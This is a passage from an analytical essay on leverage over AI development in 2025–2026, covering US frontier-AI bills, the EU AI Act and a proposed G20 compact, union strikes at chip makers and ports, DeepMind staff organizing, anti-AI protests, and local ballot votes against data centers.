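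Congress had other proposals to consider. In September, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow. The Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin had introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. It would have set uniform national standards so that companies did not face a patchwork of state laws, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). A Senate draft would also override state laws, while imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting Washington block unsafe models, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September.

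By December 4 there were three leading proposals. None would override stronger state laws, a striking change after a long fight over preemption. Hashim and colleagues found that all three would create a new regulator inside the Commerce Department to set up evaluations, and would let the government block a dangerous model. The proposals differ in how much the regulator could do before anything goes wrong.

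- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act requires approval before a developer can release an advanced model.
- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, which leaves the government a power to block but less to measure a model against.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, places government evaluators inside AI companies. It also makes developers liable for unintended harm that their models do to third parties and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures take 18 months to start.

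The difference between approving and blocking matters most when the regulator is slow or short of staff. If a developer needs approval, an office that does nothing stops the release, but if the office has to issue an order to block the model, the release goes ahead. Anthropic's draft would have made blocking even harder, because officials would have had to gather enough evidence to convince a judge, much of it from the developer. All three bills give more weight to people outside the industry, but those people are federal officials under the president. A Commerce Department that can approve one developer and refuse another will not much reassure anyone who worries about a president misusing AI, a worry that is no longer only theoretical after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

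MONITOR would partly put existing practice into law. Hashim and colleagues described its licensing as a formal version of what the Trump administration was already doing. A White House task force on superintelligence had also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Companies that receive private requests might prefer a statute because it would give them a deadline and a way to appeal in court. The public could then see the rules and elect people who would change them.

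The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act worked more openly than Anthropic had. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) came out on November 19, about two weeks before the draft, so that critics could read the outline while the text could still change. None of the three proposals had become law. A statute needs the agreement of both chambers and usually of the president, which is more parties than any of the deals above needed, and that may be why the deals came first.

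### Bargains between governments

Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants Britain to use its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to reach an agreement on AI in 2027. The proposal appears in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), which calls it the Manchester Compact and lists four aims:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
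2. Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. The public can trust that AI serves good ends such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

These concern oversight almost entirely and do not settle who may build advanced AI, who owns it, or who shares the gains. Burnham said that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future. In the days before the announcement he spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and was due to call Altman later. Consulting company heads early is sensible if he needs to know what they are building, but unions and consumer groups do not appear in the government's account.

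Britain's main offer is the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. Burnham has opened that expertise to other countries and to the companies that build the models. The institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Expertise makes Britain a useful host but gives it little leverage, because a developer loses little by declining a free evaluation. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) judged that Britain could lead on the issue but would need the United States and China on board. Burnham has also put the international agreement ahead of a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), which gives governments that British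 voters did not elect some influence over when Britain gets its own rules. Passing a domestic law first might have given the other side something to bargain about.

The United States and China have reached few direct agreements on AI. Officials from both countries discussed its risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement is worthwhile, but it did not require either government to give up any chips or training runs. Their trade negotiations have affected AI more, although neither government presented them as negotiations over AI's founding terms.

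The European Union has much stronger leverage than Britain because it can close its market. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it, and tell the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A developer of that size could survive the fine, so the power to keep a model out of the single market probably gives the EU more leverage.

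Far more people took part in writing the European rules than in any of the other bargains. The European Parliament and the member states' governments passed the AI Act, and independent experts then drafted a code of practice with comments from about a thousand companies, academics and civil-society groups. Developers could choose whether to sign the code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The act binds them all, and changing it requires new European legislation.

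The Union's position has two weaknesses. First, the act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so a developer that kept its strongest model in-house to speed up its own research might leave Europe with little to withhold. Second, the United States could retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. The Commission then has to decide whether blocking a model is worth a trade war, and the developer benefits from its government's leverage without having to bargain for it.

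Other countries control supplies that are much harder to replace than customers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory used with them. If any of the three governments stopped exports, frontier training everywhere would slow within months or a few years. So far they have hardly used this leverage to ask for terms on AI. The Netherlands has blocked sales of the best machines to China, largely at Washington's urging, and Taiwan depends on American protection. Governments with such close ties to the United States may be unable to withhold supplies from it.

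Countries with no such product have workers who label training data, customers who may become more valuable later, and a signature that could lend a treaty some legitimacy. AI developers would hardly notice one country's refusal, but many countries acting together could deny them a large future market. The African Union, with 55 member states, has a seat in the G20, though a host can decide whom to invite. Trump said in November 2025 that South Africa would not be welcome at the 2026 G20 summit in Miami.

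The necessary parties, judged by what others gave up to get their consent, were nearly always governments with a legal power, companies with a technology that had no good substitute, or states with something scarce to sell. No union signed any of the deals below, though unions have made some separate agreements with developers. Ordinary people had influence where an official who answered to them could already refuse.

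| Bargain | Parties | No known part in it | How the terms can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's restructuring | OpenAI, Microsoft, investors, two attorneys general | Users, residents of other states and countries | New contract, or board action after notice to the attorneys general |
| Military use of AI | Defense Department, Anthropic, OpenAI | People whom the military might watch or target | New contract or court ruling |
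| Cryptography pause | NSA, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Banks, hospitals, foreign governments and other users of encryption | Private request, or a formal rule if the NSA gets one |
| Chip sales to China | White House, Commerce Department, Nvidia, AMD, China's government | Voters in both countries | New license terms, or a refusal to buy |
| Gulf data centers | US, Emirati and Saudi governments, chip and AI companies | Gulf residents and migrant workers | License conditions on each shipment |
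| EU AI Act | EU institutions and member states, with comments from companies and civil society | People outside the EU | New EU legislation |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Britain, after talks with developers; G20 members to follow | Most countries outside the G20 | Not yet settled |

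## What unions, laboratory staff and protesters can withhold

No union, staff group or protest movement signed any of the main AI bargains of 2025 and 2026. They may still have leverage that they have either not used or used only to raise their own pay. A union can stop a port or a chip plant, and laboratory staff can stop research. Protesters can stop very little by themselves, so they depend on persuading others to refuse to cooperate.

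### Strikes over AI and automation

Hollywood's writers won the best-known union terms on AI after the Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023. Under their contract, AI output does not count as literary or source material, so a studio cannot have a model draft a screenplay and then pay a writer the lower rate for a rewrite. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio cannot require it and must tell writers when material it gives them came from AI. The guild did not get a ban on training models with its members' scripts, only the right to argue later that such training breaks the contract or the law. These terms protect a writer's pay on each project, but a studio can still order fewer scripts.

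The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also faced the risk that studios could replace striking actors with digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of their faces or voices. Its 2023 film and television contract required consent and payment for replicas. Its 2025 video game contract, won after a strike of more than ten months, also lets performers suspend their consent to new replica material during a strike. Without that clause, a company could keep using a striking voice actor's replica to produce new material. Few office workers whose employers train AI on their emails and code have similar protection.

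Dockworkers have gone further and limited which machines employers can use. In October 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. Its new contract runs to 2030, raises wages by 62 percent over six years and keeps a ban on fully automated equipment. Employers can bring in semi-automated cranes only if they also add union jobs. Dockworkers can get such terms quickly because cargo piles up from the first day of a strike, whereas the studios could keep selling finished films and old shows for months.

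In 1960, the West Coast longshore union let employers mechanize in return for about $29 million over five and a half years, which paid for early retirement and guaranteed wages. Its members did well, but container shipping later needed far fewer dockworkers, so the next generation had less to bargain with.

Some unions now want a veto over AI before it arrives. According to The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026), Hyundai Motor's union has declared that "not a single robot can enter the factory without agreement". It also wants any investment in new technology to require workers' consent. Its members began a three-day partial strike on July 13, mainly over bonuses, that could have cost the company more than 18.7 billion won (about $13 million) an hour. Hall expected demands like the veto once layoffs began, but Hyundai's workers are making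 them earlier. In Australia, some dockworkers want a shorter week with no loss of pay, which OpenAI's policy paper also suggests.

### The chip makers

A strike at Samsung or SK hynix could affect the supply of AI, because the two South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need. In the spring of 2026, Samsung's largest union demanded a share of the profits from the AI boom and called a general strike for May 21. Its leader, Choi Seung-ho, had told members in April that an 18-day strike would cost 18 trillion won (about $12 billion) in operating profit. Samsung settled on May 20, and 80 percent of the members who voted approved the deal, as Kwon (2026) reported for the Korean outlet iNews24 from a parliamentary hearing. Choi told the hearing that the union had not bargained on the premise of a strike, which is hard to reconcile with its having called one for the day after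 the settlement.

Some Samsung employees will get bonuses of more than $400,000. SK hynix reached a tentative agreement with its unions in August, which reduced the risk of a general strike. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages*, reported that employees would split 10 percent of operating profit, or roughly 700 million won each, and receive 60 percent of that in company stock. Per person, these workers have secured far more of the gains from AI than OpenAI or Anthropic has proposed for the public.

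Few other people benefited. At Samsung, the special bonus went to the memory chip business, while employees who make phones, televisions and appliances got 6 million won, about $4,000. By August their union was demanding 1,000 Samsung shares for each of them (Lee, 2026, *Samsung's semiconductor-consumer divide deepens from pay dispute to labor talks*). The union that won the deal lost so many members that by June it no longer represented a majority of the workforce (Fan, 2026, *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks*). Choi said the union would consider the contribution of subcontractors' employees in the 2027 talks. By October the labor ministry had issued guidance that unions cannot hold industrial disputes over bonuses tied to a percentage of profit. If courts accept that reading, the tactic may not work again.

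Neither deal is known to affect who may buy the chips or what they may be used for, but Samsung's workers have tried to influence at least one larger decision. In July, *Samsung's Honam semiconductor investment faces union pushback as 80% oppose project* (Fan, 2026) described union opposition to a plan for chip plants in the southwest of the country. Unions that can contest where a company builds its plants might one day also contest which customers it supplies.

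Workers who don't make AI hardware can also have leverage over it. Chen (2026) reported in *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply* that a June 2026 strike by drivers who deliver ready-mixed concrete disrupted construction of Samsung and SK hynix plants. These drivers will probably still be hard to replace when AI can do most office work, so they could keep this power longer than better-paid office workers.

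### Why American unions disagree about data centers

In the United States, the workers with the most direct leverage over data centers are the electricians, plumbers and carpenters who build them, and they want the work. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) explains how much they depend on it. Private spending on nonresidential construction other than data centers was nearly 8 percent lower in June 2026 than a year before. Data center spending reached a record $6.5 billion in July and accounted for all of that month's growth in nonresidential construction. In Northern Virginia, the local electricians' union has taken on hundreds of new apprentices.

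North America's Building Trades Unions, a federation of 14 construction unions, announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March 2026. In April it announced a labor agreement for the data center campus that Oracle and OpenAI are building in Michigan. Its member unions have also fought proposals to halt construction. They have a reasonable defense, since a company that could not get union labor in Michigan might build with nonunion labor in Texas. But in return for jobs and training, they are giving up leverage that they have only during construction, because a finished data center needs a small staff and the electricians who wired it can no longer delay it.

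Other unions would rather stop data center construction. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) reports that National Nurses United, the American Association of University Professors and the flight attendants' union support the moratorium bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez. Tyler Turner, the president of a union of office employees, has argued that labor must unite against data centers because of the technology they make possible. Nurses and office staff may be right about their interests, but their strikes would close hospitals and offices, not construction sites.

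The American Federation of Teachers has ties to both sides. It works with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI. Its president, Randi Weingarten, appeared at an event where Sanders presented the moratorium bill, but she later said the union did not support a national moratorium. Mills Rodrigo adds that union members' savings depend partly on a stock market that AI companies have pushed up. The leaders of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, have therefore been reluctant to side with the seven in ten Americans who oppose a data center in their area.

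The federation can agree more easily on the right to bargain. AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asks for worker input in AI research, development and deployment, as well as at the bargaining table. On November 30, 2026, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to unions, published *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*. It points out that unions have already won limits on surveillance and protection against job loss, and asks lawmakers to pass bills such as the PRO Act. That bill would fine employers who illegally punish organizers, ban the permanent replacement of strikers and help new unions reach a first contract. The House passed versions of it in 2020 and 2021, but the Senate never did.

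An earlier paper from the think tank, *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI*, also recommends that Congress extend bargaining rights for public employees. Those rights may matter for more than pay if governments begin to automate the jobs of officials who could refuse an improper order.

These proposals would help workers bargain over how their own employers use AI, but American law separates working conditions from decisions about the direction of a business. An employer may have to negotiate over the effects of closing a department, for example, but often not over whether to close it. German employees have a stronger position, because their elected works councils can block technology capable of monitoring staff until management agrees to terms or an arbitration panel decides. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* uses Deutsche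 Telekom as a case study to argue for giving American workers more power over AI. But even the German system would not give the company's staff any say over who builds the models the company buys.

### What laboratory staff have done with their leverage

The people who build the models are much closer to that decision. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, they showed how much power they had. Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs. Altman returned that week, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

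Few strikes have worked so fast, but the circumstances were unusually favorable. The staff could all move to one employer, so OpenAI stood to lose nearly everything and they stood to lose little. They had the chief executive on their side and an upcoming share sale to protect. They also used their leverage against the board, which was supposed to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its investors. The revolt is good evidence that researchers can dictate terms to a frontier developer, but not that they would do so for the public.

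Staff have had less success when they have opposed their own management. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. A year later, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their companies to refuse the military uses that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI made its deal with the Pentagon anyway, and Google announced a classified Pentagon contract in April. The signatories had not threatened to stop work.

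Google DeepMind's London staff have since tried to build an organization that could make such a threat. On May 5 they asked management to recognize two unions. They wanted Israel and the US military to stop using Google's AI, according to Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). Organizers also discussed "research strikes", which would stop work on products such as Gemini, JBizNews' *Google DeepMind UK Staff Move to Unionize* reported. Two weeks after the request, Google declined to recognize the unions and offered talks through a public mediator. On November 12 the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which drew on an account in WIRED. The ballot would cover 1,000 to 1,200 people.

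Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, interviewed some of the organizers. They want a contract that lets employees refuse projects on ethical grounds, especially technology for automated killing or mass surveillance. Management says the law lets staff negotiate over hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts the company takes. Google seems to be right about compulsory bargaining, because recognition through the committee covers only pay, hours and holiday. British law also protects strikers only if their dispute is mainly about work. That may be why the organizers ask for a personal right to refuse, which would make an objection to a military contract a matter of working conditions. Google would still have to grant this right voluntarily, and would do so only if it feared losing the staff.

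It does have reason to fear that. Steinhorn's sources said that researchers are hard to replace, that management worries about people leaving and that the company has gone years without layoffs. A single departure has already had some effect. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, stayed away from work after the Pentagon deal by combining sick leave with holiday, and resigned in October. She then published her employment terms, which barred researchers for life from disparaging DeepMind. The company is now considering changing that clause, including for people who have already signed it, but the military contracts remain in place.

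Organizing at other laboratories is less advanced. Only 3.7 percent of Americans in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that staff at American laboratories worry more about human extinction than about weapons contracts. Some staff at Anthropic were reportedly interested in organizing to prevent a concentration of power inside the company. Such a demand would be closer to one about founding terms than anything the chip workers have asked for.

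### When AI does the laboratories' work

The DeepMind organizers told Steinhorn that they wanted a union before the company could claim that automation had made researchers replaceable. AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so the organizers may not have long. But AI that helps researchers affects their leverage differently from AI that can do research without them. The invented figures below show how much research a laboratory completes in a year.

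| Stage | Staff and AI together | AI alone | Lost if the staff leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little AI help | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| AI as assistant | 300 | 60 | 240 |
| AI as researcher | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |

In the second stage, AI does much of the work, but a walkout would stop more research than before because each researcher now directs so much of the AI's work. The share of research lost falls only from 100 to 80 percent, which a laboratory in a close race with its rivals could hardly accept. In the third stage, a walkout would stop only 5 percent of research, and management could let the staff go. The staff's leverage might therefore look secure until shortly before it disappeared.

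Laboratories may reach the third stage in some kinds of work before others. Some researchers may remain essential because they choose which problems to pursue or check whether a model is safe. Fifty such researchers could organize more easily than a thousand, but the company could also afford to make all fifty very rich to keep them working. If researchers strike at one laboratory but not at another, the only result for the public may be that a different laboratory wins. A joint strike across Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT, of the kind Liguori imagined, would leave management without an alternative.

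Staff can also disclose what they know. In *AI 2027*, the slowdown begins with a whistleblower. Automation would leave fewer people who know enough to become one, and that may be the greater loss for the public, since outsiders cannot object to terms they don't know about.

### The size and results of the marches

Protests against AI have grown but remain small. PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants governments to agree on an international pause in training the most powerful systems. StopAI, a group in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban on AI that surpasses people, and its members have repeatedly blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices and gone to jail for it. In November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors because of an alleged threat from one of StopAI's founders. The group said it had already cut ties with that founder. A blockade disrupts a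 developer's office for a few hours but doesn't interrupt training, which takes place in data centers hundreds of miles away.

Broader groups joined in during 2026. A "Stop the AI Race" rally in San Francisco drew about two dozen people on September 17 (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). On October 20, a new organization, Irreplaceable, held walkouts in 50 American cities and on college campuses. The group, whose founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and national unions, asked for a pause so that the public and Congress could set rules. About two dozen people came to OpenAI's office (KQED, 2026, *‘Freeze AI Now’*).

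London had larger crowds. On November 21, PauseAI led what it called its largest rally to date, to demand a moratorium until developers can show that their systems are safe and under democratic control. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) put attendance at around 1,000, though the Turkish news agency Anadolu counted hundreds. On December 5, Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug brought hundreds more people to Downing Street to demand state controls on AI and data centers. Pull The Plug also invited the marchers to an assembly that afternoon to discuss the results of a British citizens' assembly on AI, so it was trying to connect street protest with more orderly participation.

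None of these protests has yet produced a law or a promise from a developer. Prime Minister Burnham called for humans to keep control of AI nine days after the PauseAI march, but he had also heard warnings from his own AI Security Institute, and he did not offer a moratorium. The marchers have not reached most of the people who share some of their concerns, including the majority of Americans who do not want a data center nearby. Opponents of local data centers have had more success through permits and ballot measures.

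### What mass campaigns have achieved against governments

Supporters of protest often cite *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), in which the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Each involved at least 1,000 people and tried to overthrow a government, end a foreign occupation or win independence. The researchers classed each campaign as mainly violent or mainly nonviolent, and counted it as a success only if it achieved its full aim within a year of its peak and visibly contributed to the result. By that test, 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones.

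They attribute the difference mostly to the number of participants. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000, four times as many as the average violent one, because people who could not or would not fight can still join a boycott or a march. Members of a larger campaign also have more relatives, colleagues and former classmates on the government's side.

The comparison doesn't show how much nonviolence itself contributed, because people may take up arms where peaceful protest looks hopeless. Chenoweth and Stephan tried to account for how repressive and powerful each government was, but no list of such factors is complete. Campaigns counted as nonviolent were also not always peaceful. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley, in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018), found that riots accompanied most of the unarmed uprisings that led to democracy. The evidence therefore favors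 mass unarmed campaigns over guerrilla war, but it does not show that every protester has to remain peaceful.

Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the original data had failed after at least 3.5 percent of the population took part in its peak event. Activists turned this "3.5% rule" into a target. It would mean about 12 million people in the United States and about 2.4 million in Britain, roughly 2,400 times the largest estimate of turnout at the PauseAI march.

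In a 2020 paper on the rule, Chenoweth warned against treating the figure as a guarantee. The figure describes past campaigns whose organizers were not aiming for a number, and most successful campaigns never reached it. A movement that gathers a huge crowd for one day without building wider support may get nothing. Two campaigns, in Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011, failed despite passing the threshold. The rule is also based on attempts to remove rulers or occupiers, so it is weak evidence of how many people it takes to win a licensing law. Winning a law may take far fewer people, because a legislature can pass one and stay in office.

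Success has also become rarer. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded 65 percent of the time in the 1990s but less than 34 percent of the time after 2010. Violent campaigns did even worse, at 8 percent. Nonviolent campaigns became less successful partly because they were smaller, peaking at an average of 1.3 percent of the population compared with 2.7 percent in the 1990s. They also relied more on demonstrations, which social media makes easy to call, and less on strikes and other kinds of refusal that reduce a government's income. Governments had meanwhile learned to watch organizers online and to divide movements without provoking a wider public. AI would help them do both. The AI protests of 2026 resemble these recent campaigns more than the earlier ones, since they consist almost entirely of marches.

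### Who would be left to disobey

Crowds bring down a government mainly by making its soldiers, police and officials less willing to obey it. In the Philippines in 1986, soldiers refused to attack the civilians who had gathered around a group of army rebels, and Ferdinand Marcos fled. In Serbia in October 2000, police largely ignored orders to stop the crowds that forced Slobodan Milošević to accept his election defeat. An officer who thinks his daughter may be in the crowd has a reason not to shoot. Once some officers hesitate, others wonder whether they will be on the losing side. Clerks, judges and broadcasters make similar calculations, with less danger to themselves or others.

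Bahrain shows what can happen when these ties are weak. The monarchy survived protests that more than 6 percent of the population joined. Most of the protesters were Shia Muslims, whom the security forces largely excluded. The government had recruited many members of those forces abroad, and in March 2011 it also brought in troops from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The forces facing the protesters therefore had few relatives in the crowd and little to gain by changing sides.

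Automated police and weapons would weaken the ties further. A human officer may hold back because a relative is in the crowd or because colleagues have gone home, but neither would affect a drone or an automated arrest system. Automation might also remove the uncertainty that makes defections spread, since a ruler could be sure how most of the force would behave. A protest could then reach 3.5 percent of the population without giving anyone in power a reason to step aside.

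People would still have to build, update and repair those systems, so some of the soldier's old power to refuse may pass to engineers. DeepMind's staff are making an early attempt to use it by asking for the right to withdraw from work on automated killing. But there are far fewer engineers than soldiers, and they would usually have to refuse months or years before anyone gave the order to fire. After that, only the few people still able to switch the system off could refuse, or the AI itself if its developer had trained it to disobey such an order.

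## What voters and local governments have won, and what was taken back

A data center needs land, water, zoning approval and a connection to the grid, and in the United States towns, counties and states control much of this. Residents can therefore withhold what AI companies need without a strike or a march, by voting against a site or the officials who approve it. Many did so in November 2026. Within a month, Congress had made it easier to build the power lines and pipelines that data centers depend on. In a separate dispute with the federal government, states have so far kept their power to regulate AI itself.

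### The votes of November 3

*Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states on November 3, 2026. Twenty-one of the measures were in Ohio. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects, including data centers. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) counts thirteen states, which may include votes from earlier in the year.

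The measures took several forms. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban on data centers into its city charter. Some Ohio measures set zoning rules, and others challenged a council's decision to rezone land. Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group, supported charter amendments in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed, several with around 70 percent of the vote or more. A charter is a city's constitution, so a later council normally cannot repeal a ban without voters' approval. A state legislature might still be able to override the ban, because American towns get most of their powers from their states.

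Residents of Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000, recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed a $1 billion data center that Meta plans to build there. The data center could draw up to 1.4 gigawatts, more than most nuclear reactors produce. A recall does not by itself cancel a project, but officials in other towns can now see that they might lose their offices for approving one.

Opponents put such questions on the ballot in places where people are already upset, so a record of 40 out of 41 exaggerates national opposition, though not by much. In an NBC News exit poll that Stanciuc cites, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community. The news site Heatmap found 71 percent opposed to one near their home, up from 42 percent a year earlier (*What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers*, 2026).

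The NBC poll also found that 56 percent of voters considered AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That figure should be read more cautiously, because the Associated Press reported in *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), published by ABC News, that data center regulation was not among the top issues for most voters. Both findings can be true, since a voter may call five or six issues major factors and still care most about prices. But six months earlier, almost nobody had named AI as the country's most important issue, so it had at least become an ordinary campaign issue.

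Data centers were a prominent issue in the races for governor. Democrats won governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Greg Abbott after campaigning for a moratorium on data centers until lawmakers write rules to protect landowners, the power supply and the state's air and water. The legislature's next session ends in mid-2027, and it does not normally meet again until 2029. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have also called for a pause. ABC News reported that Data Center Watch, a project of the consultancy 10a Labs, found that 32 of the 34 winning candidates for governor it reviewed supported stronger regulation or restrictions, including 12 who supported bans or moratoriums.

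Some politicians acted before anyone voted. On September 21, six weeks before losing his election, Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to halt data center permits. In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley at first opposed any moratorium. A Republican opponent who took a harder line attacked him, and Crowley later supported one. Candidates of both parties competed to be tougher on the technology companies, which is close to the opposite of the captured election Hadshar imagined, in which every candidate approves of what the companies are doing.

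Nobody can say how many of these races data centers decided. Democrats also won control of Congress, which suggests that some of these candidates would have won anyway, and Ruddock noted that a single issue rarely settles a statewide race. Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat elected Texas agriculture commissioner since 1986, called his promise to fight data centers critical to the result, but candidates are not the best judges of why they won. The local measures are better evidence because people voted directly on data centers, with no party labels on the measures.

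According to Stanciuc, Goldman Sachs estimated that states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45 percent of planned U.S. capacity. That figure is better read as an upper limit on what the votes might stop than as a forecast, because a restriction can be a ban or just a rule requiring developers to disclose their water use.

### Electricity bills, water and AI

Much of the anger was about money and water. Tucker said ranchers everywhere feared for their shrinking water supplies. An organizer in El Paso told Ruddock that rural Texans resented officials who said there was no money for schools while giving billions to data centers. One research group projects that the state's sales tax exemption for data centers may cost nearly $3.3 billion. Michigan's new senator, Abdul El-Sayed, also linked data centers to the cost of living, which already concerned many voters.

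The clearest link to electricity bills is in Georgia, where voters elect the five members of the Public Service Commission. The commission sets what customers of the main utility pay and reviews the utility's plans for new power plants. Democrats won two seats in 2025, when utility bills dominated the elections. In November 2026 they kept both and won a third, which gave them control for the first time since 1996. A utility commission may have more influence than a member of Congress over whether a data center gets power, though it seldom gets national attention.

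Data centers used roughly 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023, and the Energy Department expects them to use between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028. Voters have reason to worry about who will pay for the new power plants and transmission lines. NBC asked about AI and data centers together, so its poll results don't show whether people object to infrastructure such as substations or to AI itself. In earlier polls in Iowa and Ohio, voters put AI safety ahead of winning the AI race, which suggests that at least part of the unease is about the technology.

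The difference matters because a company can settle a complaint about electricity bills by paying them. The votes quickly prompted one frontier developer to make an offer. Two days after the election, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities that host its data centers and asked lawmakers for "clear rules for how the industry builds". But cheaper electricity does nothing for residents who fear losing their jobs or think the companies should not be building such powerful systems at all.

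### What the industry's campaign money achieved

Leading the Future, a super PAC allied with the AI industry, raised about $125 million in 2025. A super PAC can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its donors included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the software company Palantir. Its network spent millions on races from South Carolina to Arizona but, in Ruddock's account, achieved little. One affiliate, Build American AI, spent heavily in Ohio, where voters then decided against data centers on every local measure.

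Other money pushed the opposite way. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, and Democrats outspent Republicans on these ads by more than three to one, according to AdImpact figures published by ABC News. The developers were also divided. In February, Anthropic had given $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favor regulating AI.

These results are evidence against the fear that AI companies can already buy the elections that matter to them. But data centers were probably unusually hard to sell to voters. People in Piqua can see the site and read their own electricity bills, so advertising has to overcome what they already know. Few voters have a similar way to judge a rule on licensing training runs, so advertising may sway them more on that issue. Money can also affect legislation without changing who wins elections, because a legislator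 who expects several million dollars of hostile advertising may weaken a bill in advance.

### The permitting law

Congress produced a very different result in the month after the election, when it passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. Two Democratic senators, Martin Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse, and two Republicans, Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee, had introduced the bill on September 30. It ran to nearly 500 pages and mostly concerned how federal agencies approve energy, transport and industrial projects. The Environmental Policy Innovation Center notes in its guide, *What's in the Senate permitting bill*, that an amended version followed on November 7. The Senate passed the bill 62 to 33 on November 19, and the House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1. President Trump signed it on December 3, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American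 Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). The new Congress was due to sit a month later.

The bill's timing looked to opponents like an attempt to get ahead of the voters. Supporters had reason to hurry because a similar bill seemed less likely to pass once Democrats took control, according to Blum's *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell complained that the bill had reached the floor without hearings and with little notice or debate, in KIRO 7's *New legislation would allow data centers on public land* (2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal argued in a November 24 statement from her office that waiting for the next Congress would allow a real negotiation, which "never occurred with the current bill".

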